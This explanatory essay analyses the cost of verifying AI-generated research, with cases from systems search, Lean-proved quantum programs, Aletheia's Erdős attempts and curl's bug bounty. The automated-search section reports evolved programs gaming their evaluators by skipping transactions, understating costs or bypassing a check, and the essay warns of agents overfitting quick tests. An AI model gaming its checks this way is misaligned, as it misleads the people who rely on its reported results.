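The last term can outweigh the others. In the earlier comparison, where checks were free and perfect, a success cost $0.50 with the weak model and $1.67 with the strong one. If the checks are still free but pass 1% of wrong attempts, and each false pass does $100 of damage, a success costs $49.50 with the weak model and $2.33 with the strong one.

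### Laboratories and expert readers

Laboratory work is often the most expensive part. According to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), finding the structure of one protein by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. A free database now offers structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold for 200 million proteins, and these can replace some experiments. AlphaFold also gives a confidence level for each part of a prediction, which helps scientists know when to use another method. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) lists this as one reason they value it.

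Most experiments have no such substitute. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, an agent that generates and ranks hypotheses, took two days to produce a list of five explanations with the same one at the top. The team could recognise the right answer because it had already done the experiments. Without them, it would have had five untested explanations. An early hint might well have shortened the work, and the company presents the result as a saving of years. Robotic laboratories may lower the cost of testing, but Google DeepMind describes them as expensive and early in development, and cells still take time to grow.

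Expert reading is also slow. The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. In its second round, 30 expert referees read 39 proofs, with two or three referees for each. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the organisers have to repeat this work for every new system.

### Dropping weak candidates early

A staged test runs a quick check on every candidate and the full check only on those that do well. If the quick check costs *a* and passes a share *s* of all candidates, and the full check costs *b*, the average cost of checking one candidate falls from *b* to *a* + *sb*. But the quick check also drops some good candidates. If it keeps a share *g* of them, the checking cost for each good candidate found is

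$$\frac{a+sb}{pg} \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \frac{b}{p}$$

so staging reduces the checking bill when

$$g > s + \frac{a}{b}$$

A quick check that kept candidates at random would have *g* equal to *s*, so it could never save more than it costs. With any quick check, the user also has to generate 1/*g* times as many candidates, which matters little when attempts are cheap.

*Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (2026) describes a search that needs to test designs in stages, because a full test of one design takes over a day. A prefetcher is the part of a processor that predicts which data a program will need next and fetches it early. The search system, DuoArchitect, adapts DuoDiscover, a framework from October 2026 in which agents use several tests of different lengths. Each agent edits a design, tries it on quick tests called yardsticks, which take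 between one second and 34 minutes, and submits only promising designs for full grading.

Suppose the full test takes 24 hours and a 34-minute screening test passes one design in ten. Running the full test only on designs that pass screening reduces the testing time for each good design found, provided that screening passes more than about 12% of the good designs. If it passes 80% of them, that time falls by a factor of about 6.5.

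A yardstick stops being useful when its ranking of designs no longer matches the full test's. Agents that work against it for long enough may also find designs that do well only on the yardstick. DuoArchitect therefore reruns the agent's yardstick on each submitted design and logs how well the results agree with the full test. The log reports this as τ, which usually stands for Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. At a τ of 0.6, the tests put 80% of pairs in the same order. The log covers only submitted designs, so it doesn't show whether a yardstick wrongly rejected good ones. Running the full test on a few randomly chosen rejects would give an estimate of how often that happens.

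Finding out whether a quick score picks good answers also costs money. Sarkar and Baichoo calculate that for a benchmark of 100 questions, a standard design needs 192,000 answers to measure the change in accuracy from one attempt to 64 to within about three percentage points, while their own method needed 79,133.

### Which problems suit automated search

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, argue that research on computer systems suits automated search because a simulator can measure performance cheaply. They tried 11 tasks, including job scheduling and load balancing, mostly with OpenEvolve. Each search took between 40 minutes and 12 hours and cost at most $20. They list three conditions for a good fit:

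- **Isolated changes.** The search should only have to rewrite a small piece of code, such as a scheduling rule. Protocols that keep many machines in agreement are a poor fit, because their parts interact.
- **Reliable evaluation.** It should be easy to tell which of two programs is better and whether both still do the job. No general method can decide whether two database queries always return the same result, for example.
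- **Cheap evaluation.** A search may need hundreds or thousands of tests. If each one takes hours and costs hundreds of dollars, the search can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The results fit the third condition. Compressing a model's weights, which relies heavily on graphics processors, was the slowest of the 11 tasks, and its result was 14.2% worse than the baseline on the main quality measure.

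The bills exclude the few hours to few days that researchers spent writing prompts and evaluators. At $50 an hour, one working day costs $400, 20 times the highest bill for a search. The simulators can be short; for example, the one for balancing load across graphics processors had 168 lines of code.

Cheng and colleagues also say it is easy to verify that a load balancer has scheduled every task. The check is easy to run, but someone has to think to include it. Their 11 tasks include transaction scheduling and Cloudcast, where Oved and colleagues later found evaluators that gave high scores to programs that skipped transactions or understated their costs. In Cheng's own work, some programs for detecting failures in multi-agent systems got high scores by bypassing a stage of the evaluation. When the search tested a policy for renting cheap but unreliable cloud machines on only one pattern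 of availability, the policy did worse on new workloads. For the main run, the team used 30% of the workload records during the search and reported results on the full set.

Even a perfect search would speed up only part of a project. In a survey of 31 doctoral students in the field, designing algorithms took 21.5% of project time and evaluating them 20.1%. If both took no time, the other 58.4% would remain, and a project would finish at most 1.7 times as fast.

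### Proofs in place of tests

Some programs are impossible to test at full size. A quantum program that helps simulate the enzyme cytochrome P450, which breaks down most drugs in the body, needs hundreds of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Fully describing the state of 333 qubits takes 2³³³ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No ordinary computer can therefore run the program to test it, and today's quantum processors are too small to run it.

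Google DeepMind replaced the test with a proof. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026), teams of agents write quantum programs to meet a formal specification, then prove in Lean that each program is correct and how many resources it needs to run. The proof provides both the validity check and the score. The agents cut the resources needed for one arithmetic routine by a factor of 290 and improved simulations relevant to drug metabolism, photochemistry and fusion by factors of 2.5, 8 and 11. According to the Chinese news report *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (凤凰网, 2026), the fusion program now needs 4,338 error-corrected qubits instead of 5,650.

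According to the news report, people chose the research directions, wrote the specifications and supervised the agents. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so it doesn't catch errors in the specification. Adamczewski and Bloom took precautions against this in their Erdős benchmark. Their checker compares the theorem a model has proved with a trusted copy of the conjecture and replays the whole proof from scratch, so a model can't redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial or add the conjecture as an assumption. Software translated 18 of the 68 conjectures into Lean, and Bloom read each translation to make sure it kept the original meaning.

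Even after a proof, a problem's wording can leave doubt about whether it has been solved. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom count seven problems among those nine statements, only four of them unambiguously solved. The answer to one of the others depends on which of three meanings of "density" is intended. The agent disproved one version and proved another, and the third is still open.

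Proof checking is also limited because Lean's library lacks many standard results, so a model may have to rebuild them before it can formalise a correct argument. But translating arguments into Lean has become much cheaper because agents can now do it. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), agents formalised the main theorems of two research papers on Erdős problems, one of which took 8,513 lines of Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the results on ten open problems that OpenAI released in August 2026 all came with Lean proofs.

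### Seven hundred conjectures and a team of readers

When an answer has no formal proof, a model can do the first check. Google DeepMind tried this from December 2 to 9, 2025, when it ran Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then listed as open in Bloom's database of Erdős problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to the answers.

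The team could not read all 700, so a model judge inside Aletheia filtered them first. Mathematicians, most from other fields, then quickly cut the pool to 27 answers worth close study. A smaller group of specialists examined these and asked outside experts when they couldn't tell whether a result was new.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers its judge passed as potentially correct | 212 |
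| Answers the team could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem as Erdős meant it | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The judge cut the team's reading by about 70%. But 137 of the 200 graded answers were fundamentally flawed, and only 13, or one in 15, answered the intended question. The team didn't read the answers the judge rejected, so nobody knows how many of those were good. If none were, the judge passed roughly 28% of the others.

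The other 50 technically correct answers solved a problem that the wording allowed but Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. The mismatch was harder to spot in Problem 75, where Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial question and the website had copied the wording accurately from one of Erdős's papers. A proof checker would have accepted the answer, but outside experts found that the paper itself had misstated the problem.

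The longest step was finding out whether anyone had solved the problems before. For five of the 13, Aletheia had located an existing solution, and for another three it had rediscovered one. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered problem 1089, apparently without its authors noticing. The last round of checks reduced the number of apparently new solutions from nine to five, and it is four in later accounts, including *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. A model can also reproduce an argument from its training data without identifying the source, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". Every additional answer therefore needs a literature search, which formal verification can't replace.

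The results were modest for so much work. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the five would merit a research paper by itself, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. Today's models solve much harder problems and often supply a formal proof, so people don't have to check those solutions for errors. They still have to search for earlier solutions and check how the problem is worded. Adamczewski and Bloom reduced both tasks by choosing important, well-studied conjectures and reviewing their statements before any model tried them.

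### Reports that other people have to check

The Erdős team read the answers that its own agent produced. When strangers have to check the answers, the sender has no reason to consider that work when deciding how many to send. This happened to curl, a widely used free program for transferring files. The project began in April 2019 to offer rewards for reports of security flaws, and it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, about $1,150 each.

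*The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), by curl's founder Daniel Stenberg, explains why the project stopped paying rewards for bug reports on January 31, 2026. The share of reports that described a real flaw fell from more than 15% to below 5% starting in 2025, so the team went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than 20. Stenberg blames a flood of worthless AI-written reports, a drop in quality among the rest, and reporters who exaggerate a finding but won't help to fix it. Debunking bad reports was time-consuming and took what he calls "a serious mental toll". In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that rewards gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

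The threshold formula from the previous section shows how strong that incentive is. Suppose a report costs $1 to generate and an expert takes half an hour to assess it, at a cost of $50. A sender who paid for both would need at least a 4.4% chance of earning the average reward to break even. A sender who pays only for the report needs only a 0.09% chance, so a search that is wrong 99.9% of the time is still profitable.

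HackerOne, the company whose platform handled the reports, compared curl with other projects that pay rewards, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Reports to those projects had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the past year, while reports to curl rose sharply. Stenberg doesn't know why curl received more reports, so its experience can't be assumed to apply to all reward schemes. He told The Stack, a technology news site, that such schemes have been good for open-source software but that the volume of poor reports now puts them at risk.

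Code contributions caused curl much less trouble than security reports, although maintainers of other projects complain of poor AI-written code. About 200 automatic jobs test each change to curl before a person spends any time on it. A security report is a written argument, so a person has to read it.

Some people suggested charging senders a small fee for each report to cover part of the cost of checking it. Stenberg rejected this for now because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would deter people with real findings. Senders can also do the checking themselves. In Anthropic's scan of open-source software, human experts assessed many of the flaws that the model had rated most serious.

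Mathematicians have faced a smaller version of the problem. Social media posts credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving Erdős problem 333, but Feng's team pointed out that the solution was already in the literature. Thang Luong, who leads the Aletheia project, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them.

### Hypotheses waiting for a test

Laboratories have the same imbalance. Google DeepMind says many scientists already struggle to get enough time in facilities to run their experiments, and it expects the shortage to get worse as agents produce more hypotheses. It suggests that public research bodies rent out bench space to people who want to test a prediction, and that governments help pay for automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has already put $100 million towards a national network of them.

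A longer list of hypotheses can still be worth having if somebody can rank it well enough before testing. Suppose a laboratory can test only one hypothesis, and the quality of hypotheses follows a bell curve. If the correlation between the ranking and true quality is *h*, the top-ranked of *n* hypotheses is on average $h\,m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_n$ is the best-of-*n* factor from earlier. With a perfect ranking, going from 10 hypotheses to 100 raises this average from about 1.5 to 2.5. With a correlation of 0.3, it rises only from about 0.46 to 0.75, and with no correlation it stays at zero.

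Google DeepMind describes one case in which its agent, Co-Scientist, seems to have ranked drug candidates well. Gary Peltz, a Stanford University researcher, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two from the literature, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to show that the agent ranks candidates better than an expert, and finding out which ones worked still took laboratory tests.
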